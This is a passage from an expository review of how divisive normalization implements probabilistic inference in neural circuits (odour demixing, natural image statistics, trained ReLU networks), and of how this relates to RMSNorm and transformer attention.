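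These neurons are more abstract than the spiking cells in the 2006 model. Each one carries a fixed linear mixture of the parameters. The model decodes the parameters, computes the products and divisions on them, and mixes the results back into the population. The simulations therefore test whether the algorithm still works in continuous time and with noise, but leave open how cells would carry out the nonlinear step. As Haefner and colleagues explain, the weights in the numerator and the denominator are determined by the input population's code and by how strongly the variables depend on each other. A brain that used this scheme would need to have learned those dependencies.

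Raju and Pitkow point out that neuronal nonlinearities other than a literal division in each cell can have the same effect on the encoded parameters. *Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks* reports essentially the same computation in a simpler network with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units. Raju and Pitkow therefore recommend that experimenters look for the algorithm in how the few parameters encoded by a whole population change, since a single neuron's response curve may reveal little about it.

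## Assigning spikes to odours: division as the sharing of credit

The exact calculation for smell doubles in size with each additional odour that might be present, and Latham's fitted network handled only four odours. *Complex Inference in Neural Circuits with Probabilistic Population Codes and Topic Models* (Beck, Heller and Pouget, 2012) replaces the exact calculation with an approximation that grows only in proportion to the number of odours. The network still uses division, but to work out how many of each input neuron's spikes to assign to each odour.

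### Where a spike came from

Mammals have a few hundred types of olfactory receptor neuron. Each type responds to many chemicals, so a single spike could have been caused by coffee, strawberries or many other odours. Latent Dirichlet allocation was developed for a problem of the same form in text. It treats a document as an unordered collection of words and assumes that each word comes from one of several topics. A document might be 80% about coffee and 20% about strawberries, and a word from the coffee topic might have a 5% chance of being "bitter". In the olfactory version, odours correspond to topics, input neurons to words in the vocabulary, and spikes to occurrences of those words.

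Written in terms of spike counts, the generative model (the assumed account of how the data arise) is

$$c_k \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha_0, C^{-1}), \qquad N_{jk} \sim \text{Poisson}(\beta_{jk}\,c_k), \qquad R_j = \sum_k N_{jk}$$

Odour $k$ has an unknown intensity $c_k$, drawn from a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers. A small $\alpha_0$ makes most odours weak in most scenes. Neuron $j$ fires a share $\beta_{jk}$ of odour $k$'s spikes, and $N_{jk}$ is the number of neuron $j$'s spikes that odour $k$ caused. The brain receives only each neuron's total spike count $R_j$.

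If the intensities were known, it would be easy to divide up the credit. When independent Poisson counts add up to a total, each spike in the total came from odour $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\beta_{jk}\,c_k}{\sum_i \beta_{ji}\,c_i}$$

This is the responsibility of odour $k$ for a spike in neuron $j$. The numerator is the number of spikes that the odour is expected to contribute, and the denominator is the number expected from all odours together. Summing over odours applies the sum rule, and dividing by the total applies Bayes' rule. But the expected numbers depend on the odour intensities, which the animal is trying to estimate, and to estimate them it needs to know which spikes belong to which odour.

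### Going back and forth

Variational inference gets out of this circle by replacing the true posterior with a simpler distribution and making the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them as small as it can. The simplification is to treat the origins of the spikes, the intensities and the odours' firing patterns as independent of one another once the data are in. The approximate posterior over each intensity is then a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_k$, and the algorithm alternates between two updates:

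$$p_{jk} = \frac{w_{jk}\,e^{\psi(\alpha_k)}}{\sum_i w_{ji}\,e^{\psi(\alpha_i)}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \alpha_0 + \sum_j R_j\,p_{jk}$$

The first update computes responsibilities from the current intensities, and the second adds up the spikes credited to each odour. The network's learned weight $w_{jk}$ takes the place of $\beta_{jk}$. The digamma function $\psi$ gives the average log intensity under the gamma distribution, apart from a constant that is the same for every odour and cancels in the division.

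The mean intensity is proportional to $\alpha_k$, but the update uses $e^{\psi(\alpha_k)}$, which is smaller than $\alpha_k$. It is roughly $\alpha_k - \tfrac12$ when $\alpha_k$ is above 1, and only 0.14 when $\alpha_k$ is 0.5. The algorithm therefore discounts odours whose intensity is uncertain. It falls between a plug-in estimate and full marginalization because it uses a single number for each intensity, but one that depends on the uncertainty.

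Suppose one neuron fires 12 spikes and all the others stay silent. Only coffee and strawberry are possible, and their known weights onto this neuron are 0.3 and 0.1. Both odours start at $\alpha_k = 1$, and $\alpha_0$ is also 1.

| Round | Coffee's predicted contribution | Strawberry's | Total | Coffee's responsibility | Spikes credited to coffee and strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 9.0 and 3.0 |
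| 2 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 3.20 | 0.89 | 10.7 and 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 0.18 | 3.54 | 0.95 | 11.4 and 0.6 |
| Settled | 3.67 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 0.98 | 11.7 and 0.3 |

In the first round the intensities are equal, so only the weights matter. Coffee gets nine spikes, which raises its estimated intensity and therefore its predicted contribution in the next round. This example is small enough to compute the exact posterior by summing over the 13 ways to split 12 spikes. This posterior assigns 11.5 spikes to coffee and 0.5 to strawberry, so the approximation is close but slightly overconfident.

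If neurons that respond to strawberry but not to coffee fire 100 spikes in the same sniff, the updates settle with 98% of the first neuron's spikes credited to strawberry. The first neuron's spikes and weights haven't changed, and there is no direct evidence against coffee, but strawberry already accounts for the spikes. Statisticians call this explaining away, where evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another that could have produced the same data.

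### The same updates at synapses

In the network, one output neuron stands for each odour and fires at the rate $\alpha_k$. The log of the gamma posterior is linear in $\alpha_k$, so this is a linear PPC. With each odour's normalizing factor included in the weights, the dynamics are

$$\frac{d\bar N_{jk}}{dt} = w_{jk}R_j - \bar R_j\,\bar N_{jk}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} = \alpha_0 - \alpha_k + e^{\psi(\alpha_k)}\sum_j \bar N_{jk}$$

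where $\bar R_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,e^{\psi(\alpha_i)}$ is the output layer's prediction of input neuron $j$'s activity. $\bar N_{jk}$ is the signal at the synapse from input $j$ to output $k$. The first equation contains no division sign, but it settles where $\bar N_{jk} = w_{jk}R_j/\bar R_j$. Inhibition pooled from the whole output layer therefore divides the signal at each synapse. The second equation settles at the second variational update.

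No single quantity in this circuit equals a responsibility, so an experimenter would have to combine a synaptic signal with the cell's own activity to find it. In the settled example, coffee's synapse carries $0.3 \times 12/3.75$, or 0.96, and the cell body multiplies this by $e^{\psi(\alpha_k)}$, about 12.2, to get the 11.7 credited spikes. Dividing that by the 12 observed spikes gives the responsibility.

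The multiplication at the cell body makes active neurons respond more strongly to their inputs, an effect Beck, Heller and Pouget call superlinear facilitation. They also derive a learning rule, similar to Hebb's, in which a synapse strengthens when its signal coincides with activity in the cell. They predict that cells with stronger total input return to baseline faster.

Their evidence comes from simulations, in which the network's values of $\alpha_k$ agreed well with those from the standard algorithm. The agreement was weaker for weak odours, partly because the two can settle on different local optima. It was much closer when they let intensities change smoothly over time, though that version needs a second division at the cell bodies, like the one required for tracking a moving object. Both comparisons are between the network and the variational approximation, so they don't measure how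 far the approximation is from the true posterior in realistic scenes.

### A softmax over causes

Taking logs of the terms in the first update gives

$$p_{jk} = \text{softmax}_k\big(\log w_{jk} + \psi(\alpha_k)\big)$$

In the second round of the example, the scores are 1.05 for coffee and −1.05 for strawberry, and the softmax turns them into 0.89 and 0.11. The log weight measures how probable a spike in this neuron is if the odour caused it, and $\psi(\alpha_k)$ acts, up to a constant, as a log prior for how many spikes that odour is causing in total. This softmax is the closest formal link between a proposed cortical circuit and attention weights. The scores here are log probabilities because of the generative model, whereas a transformer's scores are dot products of learned vectors.

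The two softmaxes also normalize over different things. *Attention* (Singh and Buckley, 2023) describes both with a single model in which each weight is the probability of a link between two items. If each reading token links to exactly one context token, the softmax runs over context tokens and the result is transformer attention. If each input links to exactly one cause, the softmax runs over causes. In a transformer, ten tokens can all put a weight of 0.9 on the same context token, while another context token gets almost no weight. In the odour network, each spike is credited exactly once, so more credit for strawberry means less for coffee. A transformer layer computes its weights once, while the odour network repeats its updates until they settle.

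Some artificial networks do normalize over causes. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a module that summarizes an image in a few vectors called slots. For each image feature, a softmax over slots produces weights that sum to one across the slots. Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the features, and a learned update uses this mean to revise the slot. The process runs three times. On images with up to six simple objects, the module scored 98.8 out of 100 at grouping pixels by object, compared with 60.4 for an ordinary feed-forward network in its place.

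Singh and Buckley show that a simplified form of this update equals one step of expectation maximization in a mixture of Gaussians, which alternates between updating responsibilities and cluster parameters. The full module differs from this, and *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) points out that it has no explicit parameter for how common each cause is, although the slot vectors may encode something similar. In the odour network, $\psi(\alpha_k)$ encodes how common each cause is.

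### Division because of the noise

A ringing bell may mean that someone is at the door or that a phone is ringing. If the phone is also vibrating, the bell is no longer much evidence for a visitor, but a knock still is. Chalk, Masset and colleagues (2017), in *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields*, use this example to argue that explaining away has to act on particular inputs before a neuron combines them. In the standard formula for divisive normalization, the pool divides a neuron's drive after its inputs have been summed. A vibrating phone would then weaken a "door" neuron's response to knocking just as much as its response to ringing.

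Their model assumes that stimulus features $x_k$ add up to produce inputs $s_j$, with a background level $w_0$, and it looks for the features that make the inputs most probable. For Poisson noise, following the gradient of the log probability gives

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \eta \sum_j w_{ji}\left(\frac{s_j}{w_0 + \sum_k w_{jk}x_k} - 1\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. Each input is divided by its own predicted value, and an estimate stops changing when the weighted errors cancel. Multiplying the equation by $x_i$ shows what this means in terms of credit. At rest, the spikes credited to each active feature, $\sum_j s_j\,w_{ji}x_i/(w_0 + \sum_k w_{jk}x_k)$, equal the number that the feature predicts. These are the responsibilities from the odour network again, with the estimated intensity $x_i$ in place of $e^{\psi(\alpha_i)}$.

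So both models divide at the level of individual inputs, but they differ in what they compute and why they divide. Chalk and colleagues find the most probable combination of features, with no posterior over intensities, and they trace the division to the noise. Whenever an input's variance is proportional to its mean, stronger inputs are less reliable in absolute terms, and the ratio weights them correctly. With fixed-variance noise, the same derivation would give a subtraction, $s_j$ minus its prediction. Theorists still often choose fixed-variance noise. For example, *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) gives its neurons Poisson spikes but assumes Gaussian noise in the data they explain.

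*Demixing odors*, a follow-up by Grabska-Barwińska, Beck and colleagues, helps to show whether the division in the odour network comes from the population code or from the Poisson assumption. It derives one network that uses the variational method and another that draws random samples from the posterior. Activity stands for log probability in the first network and for probability in the second, yet both networks divide each receptor's spikes by the total predicted from all odours. In the change of coordinates, switching codes could remove the division. Here the division remains under both codes, which suggests that it comes from the Poisson assumption.

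### What recordings should show

With 40 receptor types, 400 possible odours and about three present at a time, both networks identified most of the odours within about 100 milliseconds, and both nearly always reported at least one odour that wasn't there. Behaviour would not distinguish the two networks, but neural recordings might. In the variational network, neurons for absent odours should become much less active after a sniff, because their log probability falls from about −5 to −12. In the sampling network, those neurons start near zero, so their activity can hardly drop. The variational code also ties the mean and variance of each concentration together, so an experiment that changed an animal's uncertainty without changing the average concentration could provide evidence against it. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly where to place the electrode.

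Chalk and colleagues predict that a neuron's tuning will shift away from whatever else is in the scene, because inputs that the surroundings already explain lose their influence. The neuron still represents the same thing, and in their simulations a linear readout fitted in one context worked about as well in others. They point to earlier recordings from the cat's visual cortex in which tuning curves shift in this way, and to imaging in which visual responses develop faster at high contrast. Firing rates match the prediction less well, because their time course looks nearly the same at every contrast after correcting for onset delay. A firing threshold might explain the discrepancy, but they did not fit the model to any of these data. They left their most direct prediction, that normalization should change when the variability of the inputs changes, for future experiments to test.

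*Neural Circuits for Fast Poisson Compressed Sensing in the Olfactory Bulb* (Zavatone-Veth, Masset and colleagues, 2023) maps the computation onto specific cells in the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell in the brain. In its model, mitral cells, which carry the bulb's output, represent the ratio of input to prediction, and inhibitory granule cells represent the odour estimates. Arevian and colleagues had earlier found in vitro that stimulating one mitral cell inhibits another by an amount that depends on how active the second cell already is. The Poisson circuit reproduces this dependence, but a matching circuit built for Gaussian noise does not. This supports division over subtraction in this circuit, though other divisive models might pass the same test. The study also drops the assumption of one neuron per odour, because odour responses in the brain spread over many cells.

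Recordings of mixtures are harder to interpret. In *Mixture Coding and Segmentation in the Anterior Piriform Cortex*, Penker, Licht and colleagues (2020) presented anaesthetized mice with all 15 combinations of four odorants and recorded from 56 neurons in the olfactory cortex. Most responses to mixtures were smaller than the sum of the responses to the components, and a normalization curve explained more than half the variance in 30 of the 53 responsive cells. But the curve depends only on the cell's own summed responses and levels off as they grow. It has no term for competing causes, so a good fit shows saturation but is little evidence for or against the sharing of credit. In *Odor Representations in the Rat Olfactory Bulb Change Smoothly with Morphing Stimuli*, Khan, Thattai and Bhalla (2008) could describe over 80% of responses as smooth sums of the responses to air and to two pure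 odours. Strong competition between those odours should have produced larger departures from summation.

Animals may not need to share credit among odours to detect one in a mixture. *Reading out olfactory receptors* reports that a weighted sum of signals from about 15 of the bulb's input clusters could match mice's performance without a demixing step.

*A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (Biswas and Coen-Cagli, 2026) applies iterated responsibilities to vision. Its model of the cortex alternates between inferring which segment of an image each location belongs to and inferring the features of each segment. The responsibilities for the segments weight the neurons' responses, so the responses to a still image change from one iteration to the next. With no parameters fitted to neural data, the model reproduces the burst of firing when an image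 appears, the decline that follows and the gradual fall in variability. The burst alone is weak evidence, because the subtractive version of the model by Chalk and colleagues also produces one. A more distinctive prediction is that the time course should depend on how the image divides into segments, with two-peaked response distributions near boundaries, where a location could belong to either side.

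## Contrast in natural images: division as the removal of a shared scale

Contrast multiplies the visual input, whereas odours in the models of smell add together to produce the input. Halving the contrast of an image patch halves the output of every linear filter applied to it. A linear filter is a weighted sum of pixel intensities that responds most strongly to a particular pattern, such as an edge of one orientation in one place, much like the drive of a visual neuron.

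Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, measured how pairs of neighbouring filters respond to photographs. The larger one filter's output, whether positive or negative, the more widely the other's varies, though its average stays near zero. A plot of one against the other is shaped like a bow tie. Further linear processing cannot remove this dependence, and images of white noise do not produce it. Wainwright and colleagues attribute it to structures such as edges, which drive several filters at once, all in proportion to the structure's contrast.

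### Estimating the scale

Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, had already proposed a model for such data, the Gaussian scale mixture. In its simplest form, the outputs of $d$ neighbouring filters are

$$x_i = s\,u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal N(0,1)$$

The local values $u_i$ are independent and describe the pattern in the patch. The positive scale $s$ is the same for all the filters, and the observer doesn't know it. An observer who did know it could recover the local values by dividing each output by $s$. Otherwise the outputs themselves have to supply an estimate. Their probability given $s$, and the slope of its logarithm, are

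$$p(x \mid s) \propto s^{-d}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{2s^2}\Big), \qquad \frac{d \log p}{ds} = -\frac{d}{s} + \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{s^3}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the maximum likelihood scale, and dividing by it gives the estimated local values:

$$\hat s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \hat u_i = \frac{x_i}{\hat s}$$

This is RMSNorm without the learned gains and the small constant in the denominator. If the outputs also share an unknown offset, so that $x_i = m + s\,u_i$, the same method estimates $m$ by the mean and $s$ by the standard deviation, which gives LayerNorm.

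For the outputs 5, 3, −1 and 1, the mean square is 9 and the estimated scale is 3. Dividing the outputs by this scale gives local values of 1.67, 1, −0.33 and 0.33. Doubling the outputs to 10, 6, −2 and 2 doubles the estimated scale to 6 and leaves the local values unchanged. This is correct under the model, because doubling the contrast does not change the pattern.

Strela, Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) applied this estimate to photographs in *Image Denoising Using a Local Gaussian Scale Mixture Model*. The raw filter outputs had a sharply peaked distribution with long tails, and the division made it nearly Gaussian, as the model predicts.

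### A plug-in estimate

RMSNorm uses only the most likely scale, so it computes a plug-in estimate and does not marginalize over scales. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an output of 10. If the scale is probably between 1 and 2, the local value is probably between 5 and 10. If the scale is probably between 4 and 5, the local value is probably between 2 and 2.5. A higher scale therefore lowers both the estimate and the uncertainty about it.

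Because $u_i = x_i/s$, the exact posterior mean of $u_i$ is $x_i$ times the posterior mean of $1/s$. This factor is the same for every filter, so the vector of posterior means has the same direction as RMSNorm's output and can differ only in length. Marginalization also gives a posterior spread for each $u_i$, which RMSNorm does not.

This matters less as the number of inputs grows. If the observer's prior treats every doubling of the scale as equally probable, the exact posterior means are 0.80 times RMSNorm's values with one input, 0.94 times with four and 0.9995 times with 512. For the first of the four outputs above, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 0.57, while the plug-in estimate is the single value 1.67. The standard deviation is about 36% of the mean with four inputs and about 3% with 512.

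A strong prior on the scale makes a bigger difference. A convenient choice is a gamma prior on the precision $1/s^2$ that carries as much weight as $k$ extra outputs with mean square $m$. The posterior mean of the precision is then

$$\frac{k+d}{km + \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The table shows the local value for the first output, using a prior equivalent to 12 extra outputs with mean square 1. In the last row, the same output belongs to a vector of 512 features with mean square 9, as in the small example.

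| Calculation | Output of 5 | All outputs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Average over scales, no preferred scale | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Average over scales, strong prior, 4 features | 2.84 | 3.15 |
| Average over scales, same prior, 512 features | 1.68 | 1.68 |

In the third row, the observer's prior favors a scale near 1, so the observer attributes part of the large outputs to large local values. Most of the difference from RMSNorm comes from using a prior, since plugging in the posterior mean of the precision, with no averaging, already gives 2.89. With 512 features, the same prior has little effect.

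The term $km$ appears in the denominator where divisive normalization has the constant $\sigma$, so in this model $\sigma$ represents the scale the observer expects. RMSNorm is the limit in which the observer has no prior expectation about the scale. Wainwright and colleagues reached a compatible result by fitting a different probability model to images. When they doubled the contrast of the whole visual environment, the best $\sigma$ also doubled, which shifts a neuron's contrast response curve to the right. Recordings from adapted neurons often show this shift.

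RMSNorm also departs from correct inference when the outputs are noisy. If each output includes noise of variance $\sigma_w^2$, the maximum likelihood estimate of $s^2$ is the mean square minus $\sigma_w^2$, or zero if that is negative. At zero contrast the outputs are pure noise, so the best estimate of each local value is zero, with as much uncertainty as before the image appeared. RMSNorm would instead amplify the noise to the standard size. Strela and colleagues accounted for the noise but still used a plug-in estimate of the scale, and they expected a prior on the scale to improve their results.

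### Evidence from variability in visual cortex

Goris, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, in *Response sub-additivity and variability quenching in visual cortex*, call the step that undoes the global scale "marginalization". The name fits only if the calculation averages over scales, and a neuron's average response is poor evidence of that because the two methods give such similar means. Response variability could be better evidence. Festa and colleagues assume that a neuron's activity from moment to moment samples the posterior over its local value, so the spread of its responses reflects uncertainty. Under this assumption, a larger image should make responses less variable because it supplies more evidence of a high scale, even if the part inside the neuron's receptive field stays the same.

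They tested this in the primary visual cortex of macaques. In anaesthetized animals, the Fano factor differed significantly between small and large natural images for 127 of 261 neurons, and 91% of those 127 had a lower Fano factor for the large images. The average change was small, from 1.22 to 1.15. In an awake animal, they compared images smaller than the receptive field with larger ones that evoked about the same number of spikes, and the Fano factor was 26% lower for the larger images.

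A pure plug-in estimate has no spread, so it does not predict this. But Goris and colleagues also describe a model in which the denominator of divisive normalization is noisy. In this model, stronger normalization reduces variability without any posterior over local values. The recordings fit marginalization over the scale, but they do not rule out this simpler explanation.

### Does the residual stream have a shared scale?

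RMSNorm would perform the same inference in a transformer only if the features of a token's residual stream shared one scale and otherwise had equal variance. The scale would also have to be irrelevant to the task.

Even in images, neighbouring filters do not always share a scale. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan, in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, call the question of which outputs belong together the assignment problem. Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, built a model of visual cortex that solves this problem separately for each image, whereas RMSNorm always pools over every feature. Filters in the surround join the normalization pool to the extent that the model infers a common scale, as it does within a uniform texture but not across the border between a zebra and its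 background.

Measurements of outlier features suggest that the equal-variance assumption fails too. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that the same feature was the largest outlier in 54% of layers in a transformer with 160 million parameters, and in 92% of layers in one with 290 million. A scale that varied from token to token could produce occasional extreme values, but they would not keep appearing in the same feature.

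A Gaussian scale mixture can give features unequal variances $v_i$. The maximum likelihood scale is then the root mean square of $x_i/\sqrt{v_i}$, so a feature that is usually large counts no more than any other. RMSNorm squares the raw features and applies its learned gains only after dividing, so the gains cannot reduce a large feature's effect on the divisor. Suppose 511 features have size 1 and one has size 100. RMSNorm divides by 4.5, and the ordinary features become 0.22. If only the outlier doubles, they fall to 0.11.

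Networks may use this effect. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), most tokens have outliers in the same few features, and the learned gains for those features are very small. An outlier therefore increases the divisor but almost disappears from the output, so the network can scale all the other features up or down by changing the outlier's size. A divisor that the network controls in this way is not an estimate of a nuisance variable. The learned gains can also create outliers. In the language model LLaMA-13B, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found many more outlier features after the first layer's RMSNorm than before it, and replacing the learned gains with fixed values reduced their number.

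Whether a scale is irrelevant depends on the task. Salisbury, Palmer and Rieke (2025), in *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, tracked points in 15 films of animals, plants and water, and found that horizontal and vertical velocities share a fluctuating scale. This scale depends partly on the object's distance. An animal could ignore it when judging only the direction of movement, but would need it to catch the object.

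Even when layers normalize only their own copies of the stream, its length affects later processing, because longer vectors are harder for later layers to redirect. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 10 by only 6 degrees. The evidence on how much lengths vary between tokens is indirect. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures effective depth in sixteen models and compares it with the value expected if layers made perpendicular updates. Only Gemma-3-12B exceeded the expected value, and its effective depth fell well below that value once all token vectors had the same length. Removing the most dominant direction had the same effect, so unequal lengths and outliers may be closely connected in that model.

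### Networks that learn to divide

In *Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model*, presented at the neuroscience conference COSYNE, Martos, Catoni and colleagues (2025) built the shared scale into a model of images and examined whether division would emerge from training. They used variational autoencoders, in which a recognition network turns an image into an approximate posterior over hidden variables, and a generative network turns values of those variables back into an image. In one version, a single hidden variable multiplied the combined output of all the others. The standard version had the same number of variables but no multiplier.

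After training on natural images, the multiplier followed contrast, and the other variables depended less on contrast. The full study, *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (Catoni, Martos and colleagues, 2024), measured division by comparing each variable's posterior mean with the output of the matching linear filter. In the scale version, the slope of this relationship fell as contrast rose, as expected under divisive normalization. The standard version showed no such effect.

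The standard version also inferred uncertainty wrongly. An image loses all its information as contrast falls to zero, so the posterior should return to the prior. In the standard autoencoder it did not, and uncertainty did not fall as contrast increased. The scale version showed both expected behaviors, and its variability fell as normalization became stronger, as in visual cortex. The two versions also differed when Catoni and colleagues blended pairs of handwritten digits. Uncertainty peaked at an intermediate blend for 44 of 45 pairs in the scale version, but for only 14 in the standard one. Two common methods for improving uncertainty estimates did not fix the problem in the standard version.

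These results show that a network can learn something like division when its generative model contains a shared scale. They are weaker evidence about transformers, because designers build the division into transformers and train them without such a generative model. RMSNorm also discards its estimate of the scale, whereas the autoencoder outputs its estimate and uses it to set the uncertainty of the other variables, much as gain sets certainty in a linear PPC.

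The inferred scale and RMSNorm's scale also respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. For a linear generative network, Catoni and colleagues show that the inferred scale depends on how much of the image the learned features can reproduce. An image with shuffled pixels can therefore have high contrast but a low inferred scale, which results in high uncertainty. RMSNorm's scale depends only on the vector's length, regardless of its direction.

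### The same formula for a different goal

Bucher and Brandenburger (2022), in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, derive the neuroscience formula from efficient coding rather than inference. They ask when divisive normalization passes on as much information about its inputs as possible, given an upper limit on firing rates. If noise is low and all firing rates require the same energy, the best code uses every attainable combination of responses equally often. They prove that divisive normalization does this if and only if the inputs follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, the multivariate Pareto, and the formula's exponent and weights match that distribution.

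We can see why with one neuron whose response to an input $x$ is $x/(1+x)$, when the probability of an input no larger than $x$ is also $x/(1+x)$. The response then equals the input's percentile. Inputs of 1/3, 1 and 3 produce responses of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a quarter of all inputs produce responses in each quarter of the range.

In an exploratory test on natural images, the Pareto distribution fitted pairs of filter outputs better than the multivariate t-distribution, which is a Gaussian scale mixture. Bucher and Brandenburger don't consider this result definitive and point out that other codes could be equally efficient.

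The two goals seem to conflict. An efficient code preserves information about the scale, and Bucher and Brandenburger prove that their formula is invertible, so an observer could recover the inputs, scale included, from the responses. (RMSNorm is not invertible, and their theorem, which requires a positive $\sigma$, does not cover it.) Inference about local values treats the scale as a nuisance. Yet the Pareto distribution has a shared scale of its own. In its simplest form, each input is $x_i = U_i/Z$, where the $n$ local values $U_i$ and the single shared variable $Z$ all follow exponential distributions with mean 1. Given the inputs, the posterior over $Z$ is a gamma distribution with mean $(n+1)/(1+\sum_j x_j)$. Since $U_i = x_i Z$, marginalizing over $Z$ gives

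$$\mathbb E[U_i \mid x] = (n+1)\,\frac{x_i}{1+\sum_j x_j}$$

This is divisive normalization with an exponent of 1 and $\sigma = 1$. In this environment, the same formula maximizes information and computes an exact posterior mean, so we cannot tell from a neuron's average responses which purpose the division serves. The variability of its responses might distinguish the two, because the inference account also specifies the spread of the posterior and efficient coding does not. Here the standard deviation of each $U_i$ is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ of its mean, so uncertainty relative to the mean should shrink as more inputs share the scale.

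## Marginalizing without a dedicated normalization step

The exact answer to a probabilistic problem can contain a quotient even if no neuron divides. In the theory of Beck and colleagues, units in an intermediate layer multiply and divide to perform a change of coordinates. A network of simpler units might approximate the same function, much as short straight lines approximate a curve. If ordinary networks can learn this approximation, a brain could marginalize without divisive normalization, and finding normalization in a brain area would not show that the area marginalizes.

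### Learning from correct answers

In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained ordinary networks on nine tasks from perception research, including cue combination, coordinate changes, tracking and the separation of odours. The inputs were populations of simulated neurons with Poisson noise, usually 50 neurons each. A gain that changed from trial to trial set the reliability of each population. These populations fed a hidden layer of 200 rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which sums its weighted inputs and a constant bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. No unit multiplies or divides one input by another.

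After each trial, the network received only the correct answer, such as the object's true position or whether an odour was present, and never a probability. This training can still produce probabilistic answers because the same spikes can come from several positions. The output with the lowest average squared error across those cases is the posterior mean. For yes-or-no answers, the loss function that Orhan and Ma used is lowest when the output equals the posterior probability. A large enough network with enough training therefore has to approach the posterior mean or probability. Theory does not specify how large the network must be, how many examples it needs, or how it behaves in conditions absent from its training.

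For tasks with a continuous answer, Orhan and Ma measured how far the network's root mean squared error (RMSE) exceeded that of the exact posterior mean:

$$\text{fractional error} = 100 \times \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{network}} - \text{RMSE}_{\text{optimal}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{optimal}}}$$

If the best possible error is 2 degrees and the network's error is 2.2 degrees, the fractional error is 10%. For yes-or-no tasks they used information loss. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the network's output, as a percentage of the information that the spikes carry about the answer. A network that reproduces the posterior loses 0%, and one that always outputs the prior loses 100%.

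Networks trained on the full range of gains came close to optimal in all the tasks. Networks trained on a restricted set of gains also generalized well beyond their training. In the coordinate change, for instance, they were trained with both populations at a gain of 0.25 or both at 1.25, then tested on all 25 combinations of five gains. In a separate test of cue combination, a network was trained on only 50 examples, always with equal gains for the two cues. Its fractional error across unequal gains was 10.9%, and it correctly gave more weight to the more reliable cue. This is partly because the exact answer in cue combination depends almost entirely on the summed spike counts, so a network that treats the two populations alike gets the weights right automatically.

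The coordinate change is weak evidence of marginalization because a plug-in estimate gives the same position, so Orhan and Ma added a harder test. They froze the trained network's hidden layer, connected it to a new network with an extra input population, and trained the rest to combine the old estimate with the new cue. Combining them optimally requires the precision of the old estimate, and the combined network performed nearly optimally. The hidden layer had preserved the uncertainty even though its original task did not require it.

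But the hidden layer might have preserved the two input precisions separately, leaving the later layers to marginalize. Orhan and Ma's test does not include Latham's "pure code" requirement, which would exclude this possibility.

The yes-or-no tasks are better evidence, because the output has to match the posterior. In one, the network classifies an orientation as coming from a narrow or a wide category with the same average. A tilt away from the average could come from the wide category or from measurement noise, so the right answer requires averaging over the possible true orientations. In the odour task, the network has to average over unknown concentrations and over the presence or absence of the other three odours. Simpler models that assumed the same reliability for every input did much worse than the exact calculation in these tasks.

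### One type of unit for every task

Orhan and Ma also object that the earlier theory requires a different kind of division for each task. The exact solutions they list support this.

| Task | Output | Divisor in the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate change | Mean head-centred position | The product of the two input precisions |
| Categorization | Narrow or wide category | A product of two terms, each equal to 1 plus a multiple of the input precision |
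| Causal inference | Whether two signals share a cause | In the leading term, the sum of both input precisions and the prior's precision |

A neuron that literally performed one of these divisions would be of little use for the others. Latham's fitted network partly avoids this problem, because one formula with adjustable weights handled both the two-jointed arm and the four odours. But that formula divides by one weighted sum of spike counts, whereas categorization requires a product of two. The fitting also required the exact posterior, which an animal doesn't have.

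The trained networks are also smaller. A layer with one unit for every pair of neurons from two populations of 50 needs 2,500 units, while the trained network uses 200 ReLUs. To measure how size grows with the number of inputs, Orhan and Ma found the smallest hidden layer that came within 10% of optimal, or 15% for visual search. For the coordinate change, its size grew as the number of inputs to the power 0.56, so ten times as many inputs required about 3.6 times as many hidden units. A layer of pairwise products would need 100 times as many. The exponent was 0.35 for odours and 0.18 for causal inference, and size did not grow significantly for categorization or visual search. Orhan and Ma explain the slow growth by the fact that the exact answers are mostly smooth functions of a few weighted sums, even when there are many inputs.

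Trained networks also work with inputs that do not fit a linear PPC. In that code, contrast and similar variables multiply all responses by the same factor, but in some motion-sensitive neurons, motion coherence also changes the baseline activity, and contrast changes the preferred speed. Networks trained on either kind of response combined cues nearly optimally.

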